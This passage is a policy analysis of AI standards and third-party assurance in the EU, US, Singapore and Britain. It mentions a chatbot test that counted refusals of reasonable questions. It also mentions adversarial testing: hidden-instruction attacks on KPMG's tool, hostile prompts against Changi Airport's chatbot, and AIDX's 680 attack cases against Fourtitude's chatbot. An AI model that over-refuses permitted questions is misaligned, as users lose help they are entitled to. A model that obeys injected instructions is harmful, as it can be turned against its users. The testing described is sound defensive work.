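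Outsiders can comment on a draft standard during a public enquiry, but they can't read the minutes that explain how the committee reached it. Committee members must keep each other's identities and affiliations private when they use information from outside the official minutes. This is similar to the Chatham House Rule at a workshop, but the case for it is weaker here because the finished standards will have legal force. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the public interest requires their disclosure. The Commission replies that the ruling doesn't apply to drafts and minutes because they have no legal effect. But the committee has already made its choices by the time a standard has legal effect.

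Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint to Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. She opened an inquiry in September 2025 with a letter to the Commission's president titled *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. Among other things, she questioned the Commission's claim that it wasn't responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it. The Commission later accepted that it had a duty to monitor their work in detail, and said its officials attend meetings and comment on drafts.

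Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's case record (2026). Two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that she had nevertheless asked for more openness. The finding clears the Commission, whose conduct was under inquiry, but doesn't establish that the committee is balanced.

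Some critics would take the most disputed standards away from private bodies. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* summarises the argument by Karen Yeung and her co-author Shaw that the Commission should lead this work through common specifications. That would make a public institution answerable for decisions about rights. But the Commission would have to do technical work that the committee, with far more experts, has failed to finish on time, and companies could still lobby its officials.

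### A thousand participants and separate meetings

The EU tried a more open method for its code of practice on general-purpose AI, which covers models such as those behind chatbots. The Commission's AI Office launched the drafting in September 2024 with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere. They divided into four working groups:

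- transparency and copyright
- identifying and assessing systemic risks, meaning the large-scale dangers of the most capable models
- technical measures against those risks
- governance of the risks within companies

Independent experts chaired the groups and wrote the text. Participants could send written comments on three drafts and speak at meetings, and the companies that build the models also had separate workshops with the chairs. The final version came out in July 2025.

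Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl called this privileged access. In their view, a handful of large companies could discuss the text directly with its drafters, while most civil society participants had to compete for attention in large online meetings. Before the workshops, the AI Office had said that the code was addressed mainly to the model companies and that the workshops were an addition to the meetings for everyone.

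The chairs had good reason to consult the companies, since they needed to know whether a proposed test was possible and what it would cost. But the complaint still stands, because an engineer who explains why a test is impractical can use the same meeting to argue against requiring it at all. Publishing full minutes of these workshops would have let other participants reply.

The second draft included large-scale illegal discrimination among the main systemic risks that companies would have to assess, and the third moved it to a list of optional ones. That change fits the critics' suspicion, but companies were not the only ones commenting, and some participants may have doubted that discrimination belonged with risks such as biological weapons. As with the changes to NIST's framework, the drafts don't show whose argument prevailed.

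The companies' access to the chairs matters less than it would for a harmonised standard, because the code doesn't give a presumption of conformity. The Omnibus describes the code's legal effect as limited. Companies can still use the code to show that they comply with the Act if the Commission judges it adequate, so leaving something out of it can affect what regulators look for in practice.

### Accountants, an insurer and AI agents

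In the United States, accountants are selling an assurance service for AI before governments have settled the rules. Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026) reports that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) launched the service in October 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as a combined assurance for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as sending emails or processing invoices.

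The first part, SOC 2, is an established examination in which an independent accountant reports on a company's controls over its information systems. The accountant might check that former employees can no longer log in. AICPA writes the criteria and is revising them, according to Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*. The second part, AIUC-1, is AIUC's standard for the security, safety and reliability of agents, and involves technical tests of the agent.

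The combination covers both the organisation and the product, which an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not. Its value depends heavily on the tests. The accountancy firm KPMG obtained an AIUC-1 certificate for one of its tools after what it described, according to CFO Dive, as more than 900 tests, including attempts to make the tool invent facts and to trick it with instructions hidden in its input. KPMG said the tests revealed no critical or major vulnerabilities.

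An agent that passed all 900 tests could still have a true failure rate as high as about one in 300, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an agent that processed 30,000 invoices a month could get about 100 of them wrong. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, but a determined attacker will look for methods that the testers didn't try.

AIUC-1 includes quarterly retesting, which suits agents better than a yearly audit because a developer may replace the underlying model several times a year. Sensiba, a provisionally approved AIUC-1 auditor, says the standard itself also changes quarterly to keep up with new capabilities and incidents. A buyer would therefore need to check which version a certificate refers to, since an agent that passed in January might not meet the requirements in force by October.

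Most of the praise for the service comes from organisations that profit from it. AICPA represents the accountants who carry out SOC 2 examinations, Sensiba sells audits, and KPMG was promoting its own product. AICPA and AIUC call their service the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents, a claim best read as advertising. In a KPMG announcement, AIUC says it provides certification, auditing and insurance for AI agents. AIUC also wrote the standard, so it combines jobs that the international system gives to separate organisations.

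The insurance could make AIUC stricter if AIUC, or an insurer it depends on, has to pay when a certified agent causes a loss. But certification fees give AIUC a reason to be lenient, since a customer whose agent fails may not come back. Insurance claims could eventually show which incentive is stronger, by revealing whether certified agents cause fewer losses than similar uncertified ones.

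## Trials of outside assurance on working systems, from 2025

Standards and certificates set out how an outsider should check an AI system. Since 2025, two groups have tried such checks on real applications and reported what happened. In Singapore, testing companies examined the outputs of other organisations' applications but paid little attention to how those organisations managed them. At Carnegie Mellon University in the United States, researchers interviewed the people behind two systems without testing their outputs. Both efforts give useful detail about how to carry out the checks, but much less about whether checking improves AI systems.

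### Seventeen applications in Singapore

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore government agency, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025 with its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation. By May, outside specialists had tested 17 organisations' applications, all built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) counts 16 testing firms, but one, Ragas, only gave advice. Some firms tested several applications, and two applications had two testers each. Some organisations and testers found each other, and the foundation matched the rest.

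The tester had to be a different organisation from the one that built or deployed the application, and had to test the whole application. A hospital's or a bank's tool combines a language model with the organisation's own data, instructions and filters, and any of these can fail. Sixteen of the 17 applications were in use, seven of them only in a trial version or with a limited group of users. Twelve served the organisation's own staff, and 12 had a person somewhere in the workflow, so most of the applications were not the riskiest kind.

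Each deployer and its testers had to choose which risks to test, how to measure them, what inputs to use and who would judge the answers. PwC and the bank Standard Chartered started from a long list of known AI risks and narrowed it down. Changi Airport and its testers started from what mattered to the airport and its passengers. Nearly every deployer worried about accuracy, but the ways of measuring it varied widely.

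| Application | Tester | Risk | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIND Interview's tool for screening job candidates | Fairly AI | Unfair bias | Impact ratios by sex, by race, and by both together |
| Standard Chartered's generator of emails to wealth-management clients | PwC | Inaccurate or inconsistent drafts | Rate of invented or contradictory statements; similarity of drafts made from the same input |
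| Tookitaki's anti-money-laundering assistant | Resaro | Inaccurate accounts of a case | Whether amounts, dates and names were present and correct |
| Changi Airport's chatbot | Guardrails AI and PRISM Eval | Refusing reasonable questions | Share of refused questions that the chatbot should have answered |

Test data caused the most trouble, with 13 of the 17 pairs struggling to find or create it. Public benchmarks helped with general risks such as toxic content, but none covers the questions that passengers ask an airport's chatbot. Guardrails AI therefore invented a set of typical users and had a language model write many questions they might ask. PRISM Eval attacked the same chatbot with thousands of hostile prompts.

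Most testers used only a few hundred test cases, enough to find common faults but not rare ones. Catching a failure that happens once in 10,000 times, with 99.99% confidence, takes about 92,000 prompts, not the roughly 10,000 that Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI gave in a guest article for the pilot's report. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing at least one such failure is about 63%, and with 300 it is about 3%.

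Language models judged the answers in 13 or 14 of the 17 cases (the report's table and its text disagree), and people reviewed them about as often. A model can grade thousands of answers cheaply, but it may favour answers from a closely related model. Leigh Bates of PwC mentioned this risk in another guest article, though he said his firm hadn't seen it happen. Most testers who used a model as a judge compared its grades with those of human experts, who were often too busy to do much grading.

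AI Verify Foundation drew four main recommendations from the pilot:

- Spend time at the start deciding which risks matter.
- Expect to build your own test data.
- Test the steps inside an application as well as its final answer.
- Use language models as judges, but check them against people.

The advice is sensible, and it comes from people who had just done the work. Many pairs needed only 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks, which is useful to know for a company considering outside testing. But IMDA and the foundation "sought no access" to the test results, so they couldn't report how many applications had serious faults or whether anyone fixed them.

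### A hospital's summaries, from risk to result

AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) describes one of the higher-stakes cases. Changi General Hospital had an application that read colonoscopy and laboratory reports, extracted eight facts, such as the number and size of a patient's polyps, and recommended follow-up according to a US medical guideline. The hospital hoped to use it widely without a person checking every summary, so a wrong fact could lead to a patient coming back too late. It already scored the summaries automatically, but doubted that the scores matched a doctor's judgment.

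Its tester, the consulting company SoftServe, split the problem into parts. The hospital supplied about 100 anonymised reports for which its experts had written down the correct facts and recommendation. SoftServe then wrote programs to run four checks:

1. Do the eight facts match the experts' facts?
2. Does the recommendation match the experts' recommendation?
3. Do the facts agree with each other? If the application found no adenomas (a type of polyp that can become cancerous), it shouldn't give a size for the largest one.
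4. Does the recommendation follow from the application's own facts under the guideline?

The work took about 30 hours. The scores are confidential, but SoftServe and the hospital could disclose that the application sometimes made the right recommendation from wrong facts, a problem that a tester who looked only at recommendations would have missed. For example, the application might miss a patient's several small polyps but still correctly recommend an early return because the patient also has a large polyp that calls for one on its own. The same mistake could be dangerous for a patient who has only small polyps.

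SoftServe's version of the guideline left out some unusual cases, and nobody checked the experts' answers for consistency during the pilot, so some of the application's apparent errors may have been errors in the test. According to the case study, extracting facts one at a time seemed much more accurate than extracting all eight at once. But the only facts it describes as extracted one at a time are the reference answers, which would score well when compared with themselves.

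A hundred reports is also a small sample for a hospital that wants to stop checking summaries by hand. If the application had got 95 right, its true accuracy could be from about 89% to 98%. At the lower end, about one patient in nine would get a faulty summary. SoftServe suggested that measuring real-world accuracy might take 1,000 examples, which would narrow the range to roughly 94% to 96% if the application still got 95% right.

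SoftServe could at least see the extracted facts, whereas the tester of a road safety chatbot in AI Verify Foundation's *Verify AI* (2025) saw only the chatbot's final answers. The tester could detect invented statements, but had difficulty telling whether the chatbot had retrieved the wrong passage or misread the right one. A deployer needs to know which error occurred in order to fix it.

### The sandbox and the testing guide

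IMDA and the foundation turned the pilot into a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, on 7 July 2025. According to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), each test lasts up to three months and ends in a published case study or report. The rules in AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) allow Singapore's regulators to observe, unless the participant objects. The organisers don't certify the applications, and were working towards paying part of the testers' fees, with preference for tests done in Singapore.

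Participants must publicly describe their risks, methods and measures, including how they decided what counted as a good result. The results remain private unless participants agree to share them. There seem to be no published counts of how many sandbox applications failed a test or improved afterwards.

The programme now covers a wider range of applications. AI Verify Foundation's *Making AI Assurance Work in the Real World* lists presentations on a recruitment tool, a retailer's public chatbot, AI agents for real estate, and tests in a mixture of English and Thai. IMDA also worked with Singapore Airlines and the testing company Resaro on the airline's search assistant. Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* presents the method as a reference for testers of similar tools.

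One company, Fourtitude, went through both programmes with different testers. It makes a customer service chatbot for Malaysian companies and public bodies, and feared that a model trained abroad might offend local religious or racial sensitivities. For the pilot, it wrote 68 prompts on these subjects. AI Verify Foundation's *Fourtitude.ai x AIDX* (2025) describes how the tester AIDX applied ten attack methods to each prompt, producing 680 hostile test cases, and measured how often the attacks succeeded.

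AIDX found the attack success rate hard to interpret by itself. If 5% of attacks succeed, a buyer can't tell whether that is good without knowing how other chatbots do. AIDX also ran the tests on the underlying model without the chatbot's safeguards, to see how much the safeguards helped. The published chart shows an improvement, but its numbers are disguised.

In November 2025, Fourtitude presented its sandbox test with another company, Dynamo AI. The test covered more risks, including invented answers, data leaks, and sensitivities about politics and royalty. Their main lesson, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance* (2025), was that a company can't copy safeguards from one application to another without adapting them. Two testers had now examined what appears to be the same product, but they used different lists of risks, and there are no published scores to compare.

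A common guide could make such comparisons easier. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) came out in January and draws on the pilot. IMDA also held workshops with industry, consulted government specialists, and received comments from more than 60 companies. IMDA doesn't mention consulting the people who use these applications or the people whose cases they affect.

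Testers following the guide choose the relevant risks and set pass marks, test the application's output and then its parts, and compare the results with the pass marks. The draft used in 2025 covered the risks of invented or inaccurate answers, undesirable content, data leaks, and hostile prompts. The 2026 version added bias in decisions. To check the loan system for bias, a tester could compare approval rates for men and women, or submit the same application twice with only the applicant's sex changed.

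IMDA says that no single pass mark can suit every application, and leaves each organisation to set its own. It offers ready-made benchmarks for a few common risks, but several of these benchmarks were still in development when the guide appeared. Two testers could both follow the guide on the loan system, use different prompts and pass marks, and reach opposite conclusions.

### The Carnegie Mellon procedure

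Kim and colleagues designed a procedure, with four tools, for examining an AI system from the first idea to its daily use.

A **responsibility matrix** shows how much responsibility each group has at each stage of a system's life. The rows are six groups: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users, and the communities that the system affects. The columns are the stages, from deciding whether to build the system to monitoring it. The assessors fill in the matrix for the system they are assessing and use it to decide whom to question about what.

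Using an interview guide, the assessors ask everyone what they were responsible for and what they would change. They ask leaders which alternatives to AI they considered, developers how the model performs for different groups, and deployers what would make them withdraw it. They ask affected people how the model could change their lives and how they can comment on it. They also request the data, code, test results and documents.

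The **maturity matrix** covers 41 topics, such as technical feasibility, legal compliance and plans for responding to harm. For each topic, assessors grade the team's process and the outcome separately as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading. They judge process from the interviews and outcomes from the data and documents.

A report that follows the template lists the people interviewed and the material examined, gives an overall rating and a rating for each of five stages, and recommends improvements. The weakest grade within a stage determines that stage's rating.

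| Weakest result in the stage | Stage rating |
|---|---|
| The assessors can't grade a topic because they lack access | 1: inadequate access |
| Lagging | 2: below the baseline that industry expects |
| Basic | 3: meets the baseline, but without evidence of best practice |
| Intermediate or industry-leading | 4: meets best practice |

The lowest stage rating then becomes the rating of the whole system. A company therefore can't offset a serious weakness with good marks elsewhere, whereas a Canadian department can when it adds up its impact score. But a system with one lagging grade out of 82 gets the same overall rating as a system with 82 lagging grades, so a reader needs to see the individual grades.

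### A tagging tool and a housing tool

Two members of the team tried the procedure on two systems. One was a tool that a large private company had built to label business documents. The team interviewed four employees after the company had abandoned the tool without ever putting it into service. A leader said the tool came from the business's eagerness to show that it was doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that the project was technically feasible. The developers hadn't adequately consulted the staff who were supposed to use the tool, and those staff disliked it when they tried it.

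The other system was meant to help a public agency allocate housing assistance, and was still in testing. The team interviewed seven people, including three users. One user wanted to know the model's later effects but had no way to find out. Three different teams had worked on the system in turn, and some of the earlier teams' knowledge was lost when they left. The same user had trouble remembering work done long before.

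The complaint about the tagging tool can show how an interview becomes a recommendation. The grades here are hypothetical because Kim and colleagues publish none for either system.

1. **Interview.** A designer tells the assessors that the team ended up "building something that no one was asking for".
2. **Grade.** The assessors turn to "stakeholder engagement" in the earliest stage. The process is lagging if the team engaged none of the relevant people, and basic if it engaged some of them and used some of their feedback.
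3. **Rating.** If the assessors choose lagging, the stage and the whole system can get no more than a 2. If they choose basic, a 3 is still possible.
4. **Recommendation.** The template takes its advice from the next grade up. A lagging team should engage some of the relevant people and use some of their feedback. A basic team should engage most of them and give them a way to comment later.

A single judgement about whether the team consulted "some" people or none could therefore decide whether the system meets the baseline. The advice is clear but general. More specific advice, such as letting six document clerks try a prototype before paying for the rest, would be more useful to a company. Any advice came too late for this company, which is one reason Kim and colleagues recommend starting assurance when a project is still an idea.

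The matrix's outcome grades for this topic also contain a mistake. To earn the top grade at the earliest stage, a team must have left out all the input it received. This is clearly the opposite of the intended meaning, and the equivalent entry for a later stage is correct, but an assessor who followed the text literally would give the top grade to a team that ignored its users.

A more serious problem is that the researchers collected no data, performance results or documents for either system. They acknowledge this, but under their own rules, both systems seem to require a rating of 1, "inadequate access", because evidence on outcomes is missing. The trials therefore tested the interviews fairly well but barely tested the other half of the procedure.

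The interviews also left out users of the tagging tool and anyone from the communities affected by either system. A user of the housing tool found some of the questions far from their own way of thinking and doubted that people in need of housing would understand them at all.

Kim and colleagues also interviewed six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance, after giving each a short presentation of the procedure. Most found it comprehensive and easy to learn. Two saw little risk of mistakes, while three thought errors could come from assessors' differing skills and judgement, or from not knowing beforehand what information they would need. One expert called the procedure too general, and another thought it suited general-purpose AI less well.

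One expert couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to outside assurance, because its internal teams knew the business and the system better. Three thought industry-specific versions of the procedure might make companies more willing. None of the experts had used the procedure, so they could judge only whether it looked workable.

### What a trial could measure

Every organisation took part voluntarily, and a company that expected embarrassing results had good reason to stay away. The testing firms in Singapore were hoping to find customers. Neither effort had a comparison group, and an application's own developers might have found the same faults if given 50 hours to look.

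The Carnegie Mellon researchers were also testing their own method. They used interviews about the tagging tool to design the maturity matrix, then applied the matrix to the same tool, which it was likely to fit. The housing case is a better test, but it is only one case. Part of the funding came from a university centre sponsored by PwC, which sells AI testing and tested two banks' applications in the Singapore pilot. This is another reason to want a trial by people with no stake in the method, though it doesn't make the findings wrong.

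An obvious experiment is to give two teams the same version of an application and keep them apart until both have reported. Participants in the Singapore pilot wanted standards under which two testers would reach the same outcome, and the experiment would show how far current testing is from that. It would also give a rough estimate of how many faults both teams had missed. Suppose one team finds 20 faults in the loan system and the other finds 15, with 10 on both lists, so that together they have found 25. If they worked independently and every fault was equally easy to find, the estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10, or 30, which leaves about five undiscovered. The real number is probably higher, since both teams are likely to miss the hardest ones.

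The sandbox's entry rules discourage repeat tests, because an application must add something new to what the organisers already know. Testing a familiar chatbot again would add little variety, but it could show more about how reliable assurance is than a test in another industry or of another type of agent.

Organisers could also plant faults and count how many the testers find. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *AI Agents* describes a separate trial by the Singapore government and Google, in which an AI agent identified deliberate errors on government websites, such as dead pages and filler text. Organisers could likewise alter a copy of the loan system, for instance by making it treat a missing income as zero, and see which assurance providers notice.

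Finding faults helps only if the deployer fixes them, and the 2022 survey of auditors suggests that they often don't get fixed. A tester could return after six months, repeat the tests with some new ones, and record which faults remain. The new tests matter because a developer can correct the system's responses to the exact prompts that failed without fixing the underlying problem.

It is harder to establish whether assurance reduces harm. Kim and colleagues say that truly assessing how effective their procedure is would need a randomised study over several years, which they left for future work. A cheaper version might be possible if a programme like the sandbox had more applicants than it could fund. The organisers could draw lots to decide who gets a tester now and who waits a year, then compare complaints and serious errors in the two groups. They would need many more than 17 applications.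 They would also need a way of counting errors that didn't depend on the testers, since the tested group would otherwise look worse because more of its errors had been found.

Most of this is compatible with confidentiality. The organisers of the Singapore pilot could have asked each pair whether the tests found a serious fault and whether the deployer had fixed it, and then published only the totals. Publishing every score might drive deployers away, since they may well have joined because they could keep bad results private.

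## British workshops on an assurance profession and its methods, 2025 to 2026

While Singapore put testers to work on real applications, the British government has concentrated on what testers should know, how they should behave, and how customers can tell good ones from bad ones. Officials shaped the plan partly through meetings, and a professional body that had lobbied for one part of it now leads the work. Other British workshops in 2026 covered why so few companies buy outside assurance, how banks should test AI agents, and what an assurance service might look like.

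### From roundtables to the 2025 roadmap

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) held roundtables while preparing its September 2025 roadmap. It met industry, regulators and Britain's standards and accreditation bodies, and held another roundtable with assurance providers about the skills auditors need. It also drew on an economic analysis of the market and on research into how British assurance might fit with the EU AI Act. The government lists no roundtable with consumer groups, trade unions or people whose cases an AI system had decided.

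The roadmap names four barriers to a good market:

- Quality. Customers can't tell how good a provider is. Some certificates of competence exist, but no UKAS-accredited organisation issues one.
- Skills. Smaller firms struggle to hire people who know enough about AI, law and governance. They train their own auditors because outside courses cost a lot and have little practical use.
- Information access. Companies hold back the data and documents that an assessor needs.
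- Innovation. Developers and assessors have few places to do research together, and the market gives them little reason to pay for it.

Companies that sell assurance would recognise all four, but a rejected loan applicant might have added a fifth, such as having no right to see the assessor's report.

The government valued Britain's AI assurance market at £1.01 billion in 2024, with about 12,500 jobs. It estimated that the market could pass £18.8 billion by 2035 if Britain removed the barriers to adopting AI, which would require growth of about 30% a year. The forecast has already been misreported. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) gives the date as 2030, which would require growth of more than 60% a year. One industry representative has described the potential growth as six-fold, although £18.8 billion is nearly 19 times the 2024 figure.

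Even the present size of the market is uncertain. The roadmap's foreword gives 524 companies and its introduction gives 161 "UK-based assurance firms", but the roadmap does not explain the difference. Groves and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 500 companies, of which only about 80 specialise in AI assurance. These figures measure how much providers sell, and the market could grow quickly even if providers were selling poor audits.

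### Why the government started with people

DSIT compared three ways to raise quality. Each would let a customer check something different.

| Route | What the customer could check | Main attraction | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | Whether an individual has the right skills | Confidence for customers, and a clear way into the job | Training and qualifications are still thin, and the work overlaps with cyber security, data science and privacy |
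| Process certification | Whether a method, such as a bias audit, follows a standard | More consistent services that providers can also sell abroad | Slow and costly, and it may suggest agreement on methods where there is none |
| Accreditation | Whether a firm is competent and impartial | A mark of credibility and a public list of approved firms | Few standards to judge firms against, and services that vary widely |

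The government chose the profession as its first step and judged the market too immature to get the full benefit of the other two. It also thought regulating the profession would be premature, so it began with a code of ethics and a description of the necessary skills. Certification could come later, perhaps starting with auditors because auditing is relatively mature. The government left certification of AI products out of the exercise.

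There is a decent case for this order. Experience in cyber security shows the risk of certifying too much too soon. Approval under one international scheme for security products took six months to a year on average, and many firms opted out because of the cost. A testing method may also be out of date by the time a certifier approves it, while a capable person can learn the next one.

But the shortage of standards is a problem for certifying people as well as firms and methods. If experts haven't agreed on what a good bias audit involves, whoever writes the auditors' exam will have to decide which answers are correct. The exam could then create the same false impression of agreement that made DSIT cautious about certifying processes.

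*Going pro?*, which Groves and colleagues published two months before the roadmap, gives another reason for doubt. Their interviewees said assurance needs technical skill, knowledge of law and policy, and experience of managing risk. They thought it unlikely that one person would have all three in depth, and preferred a team of specialists. One interviewee said, "You cannot code for a world you don't understand." In the loan example, a statistician could measure the gap between men and women, and a lawyer would know when a gap becomes unlawful. Someone who has studied household debt might notice that the system wrongly treats irregular pay as a sign of unreliability.

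The bank can't tell from a personal certificate whether the whole team has the necessary skills. It needs an assessment of the firm, which is closer to the accreditation that the government put off. Groves and colleagues recommend modular certificates, so that a person could qualify in a specific area such as financial services or technical testing. The bank could then at least see which specialists the team lacked.

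The interviewees generally supported certification but disagreed about who should provide it, and some doubted that it would make practice more consistent. Some also felt that standards can narrow an assessment. Groves and colleagues conducted 15 interviews, enough to show what practitioners disagree about but not how common each view is. They concluded that regulation and market pressure would probably do most to turn assurance into a profession, but noted that governments were moving away from regulation, which leaves much of that role to the market.

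### BCS and the consortium

To build the profession, the roadmap promised a consortium. The government announced it nine months later, in June 2026, under the leadership of BCS, The Chartered Institute for IT, a professional body. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* sets out what the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium should produce in its first year:

- a framework of skills and competencies
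- a voluntary code of ethics, with a process for registering people who follow it
- requirements for the information that assessors should receive
- recommendations on data standards and on fitting in with other countries
- recommendations on how the profession should grow, including whether to certify or register its members

techUK's *One year on* (2026), the programme for an event on 28 September, describes the code, the skills framework and the work on information as "underway". techUK is a trade association for technology companies and leads the consortium's industry advisory group. Two months later, on 30 November, Buckley (2026), in *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, a techUK paper, still described the consortium as driving work on the profession. There seems to be no finished code or framework yet. The consortium isn't late by its own timetable, since its initial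 term is one year, but a bank looking for an assessor in December 2026 has no more to go on than it had when the roadmap came out.

In July 2026 a new prime minister abolished DSIT, the department behind the plan. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* moves AI strategy and the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office but doesn't mention assurance policy. Penketh's *All change in government departments for the tech sector* reports that the consortium launched that same week and that BCS was waiting to hear where in government it would sit. There is no evidence that the reshuffle delayed the work, but a voluntary scheme depends on support from someone in government.

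BCS has been involved at every stage. Before the roadmap, it called for people who work in AI assurance to be registered, and the roadmap cites that call as a sign of demand. BCS wrote in *Government launches roadmap to trusted third party AI assurance* that "our recommendations feature throughout the Roadmap". It then got the job of leading the consortium. BCS's role is easier to trace than the influence of the roundtables, because the roadmap doesn't record what anyone at them argued. But this record doesn't prove that BCS changed the government's mind, since officials may already have favoured a profession.

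BCS could also gain from the result. The roadmap lists a BCS certificate in building AI ethically among the existing courses that might help people enter the field, and if the profession has a register, BCS could be the body that runs it. A professional body is an obvious choice to lead this work, but the decision about who awards the qualifications would be more convincing if it came from people who don't sell qualifications themselves.

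The other founding members are UKAS, the British Standards Institution, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the Chartered Quality Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute and two independent experts. The Ada Lovelace Institute brings a public-interest view, and Groves, first author on *Going pro?*, speaks for it in the launch statement. No consumer organisation or trade union is a founding member, and there is an advisory group for industry but none for people affected by AI systems.

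Their absence could matter most for the code of ethics. Suppose an assessor finds that the loan system treats pensioners badly, and the bank suppresses the report. The code would have to say whether the assessor may tell the regulator. The bank would want confidentiality, and many assessors would hesitate to upset a client. A charity for older people would probably want a duty to report. Because the code will be voluntary, an assessor who dislikes its rule can keep working without signing it.

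### An £11 million fund and a £10.5 million contract

The roadmap also promised an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund, with a first round open to applicants in spring 2026. In January 2026 the government announced a Centre for AI Measurement, to be led by NPL, Britain's national measurement institute, and called the centre "a cornerstone" of the fund. DSIT's contract notice, *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), gives a value of £10.5 million before tax over four years from April 2026.

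ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* describes the centre as part of the £11 million fund. If the whole contract comes from that fund, only about £500,000 is left for everyone else. But in September techUK was still planning to discuss what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications", so the government may have found more money or be counting it differently.

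DSIT awarded the contract without a competition, saying that technical reasons left no reasonable alternative. The targets in the notice are easy to meet, and include at least three research outputs a year, three events a year, and three joint research projects or industry events in total. NPL could meet these without any assessor using its work. A more demanding target would be for two laboratories to apply an NPL method to the same AI system and get the same result.

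NPL ran a call for evidence until 9 October 2026 to help it decide which testing problems to tackle first. Crick (2026) points out in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* that someone relying on a test needs to know the conditions it was run under, how uncertain the result is, and how far the result applies elsewhere.

Uncertainty matters in the loan audit, where the auditor measured a gap of 1.4 points between men's and women's approval rates, within the two-point limit. If the auditor had compared 1,000 men with 1,000 women, and the bank had approved about 60% of each, the margin of error on the gap would have been about 4.3 points either way. That is too wide to show whether the system's underlying gap was above or below the limit. Reducing the margin to 0.6 points would take about 51,000 men and 51,000 women, regardless of the auditor's qualifications or code of ethics.

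### The Glasgow workshop and how to read its poll

The AI Standards Hub held its global summit in Glasgow on 16 and 17 March 2026. Partnership on AI and NPL ran a workshop there on building up AI assurance, with a panel discussion and a live poll. Pratt, who spoke on the panel for Partnership on AI, describes the summit's attendees as assurance experts, researchers, policymakers and practitioners. His account of the discussion is the workshop's main published output.

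He reports that assessors, speaking from experience, said they do most of their work before a system is deployed, and that clients request monitoring afterwards less than any other service. This is worrying for AI agents, which may fail in ways that nobody notices at once. Participants also said that companies were adopting agents faster than standards bodies could write guidance for them.

Pratt suggests that standards for how to run a rigorous evaluation would stay useful for longer than standards that prescribe particular tests. Standards for running evaluations would leave more to the assessor's judgement, which strengthens the argument for a profession, provided the profession can show that its members' judgement is good.

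The organisers based the poll on a Partnership on AI paper about why companies don't buy outside assurance. The reasons it gives include unclear expectations from regulators, little awareness of what assessors offer, and fear of exposing confidential systems. The paper also covered policies that might raise demand, and the organisers asked participants at the workshop which looked most promising. Legislation was the choice of 46%, and greater transparency of 41%.

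Of the 76 respondents, 35 chose legislation and 31 chose transparency. Pratt doesn't specify whether they could choose more than one option. If each person had one vote, two people switching from legislation to transparency would have produced a tie, and only ten votes went to everything else, including insurance and legal protection for companies whose systems had been through assurance. If people could choose several options, the two leading policies weren't really competing, and many respondents may have wanted both.

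Chance could easily produce a gap of this size. If 66 people each tossed a coin to choose between legislation and transparency, the two totals would differ by at least four about 71% of the time. The poll therefore gives almost no reason to rank one above the other, but it does show that both were more popular in that room than the other options listed.

A larger group of the same kind would reduce the effect of chance, but its members would still be specialists, some of whom sell assurance and would benefit from a law that made companies buy it. A survey of companies that don't buy assurance would be better evidence. New York's experience is also better evidence. A law there created a market for bias audits, but few employers posted one.

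"Legislation" could mean compulsory audits for every system or a narrow duty on hospitals, so 35 people may have had different laws in mind. Pratt suggests that insurance and legal protection did badly because people understood them less well or thought them less effective. The organisers could have tested the first explanation by asking people to rate how well they understood each option before they voted.

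The same audience was a better source on demand for assurance. According to Pratt, 52% of attendees named low demand as one of the biggest gaps. Assessors know how many customers they have, so this is closer to first-hand evidence than a guess about what other companies would do. Six months later, techUK wrote that demand was "accelerating from every direction", with investors, insurers and procurement teams asking for evidence of assurance. Demand can be low but rising, so the two accounts are compatible, but neither source includes a count of contracts. A yearly count of British tenders that require outside assurance would measure demand better than another poll.

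### Demand and the order of the government's plan

If low demand is the main problem, creating a profession would address it only indirectly. A register would help a bank that already wants an assessor to choose a competent one, but it would do much less to persuade a bank that sees no need for one. The government nevertheless hopes that certified staff will make customers more confident and so bring in business.

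Cavanaugh and Camilleri would start with government purchasing. They want the AI Security Institute to help set the requirements for assurance in sensitive areas such as critical infrastructure, and UKAS to approve the firms that meet them. Government buyers would then have a list of approved suppliers, and the firms on it could use their status to win private customers. They acknowledge that the institute would need a wider remit. Their proposal also faces the same difficulty that led DSIT to postpone accreditation, since somebody would first have to write requirements that UKAS could check.

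Buckley also emphasises purchasing. Most operators of energy, water and transport networks buy AI systems instead of building them, so they can ask for evidence before they sign a contract. Suppliers could save everyone money by reusing the same evidence for several customers, but each customer would still need some tests of its own because a system's performance can depend on where it is used.

### Testing AI agents in finance

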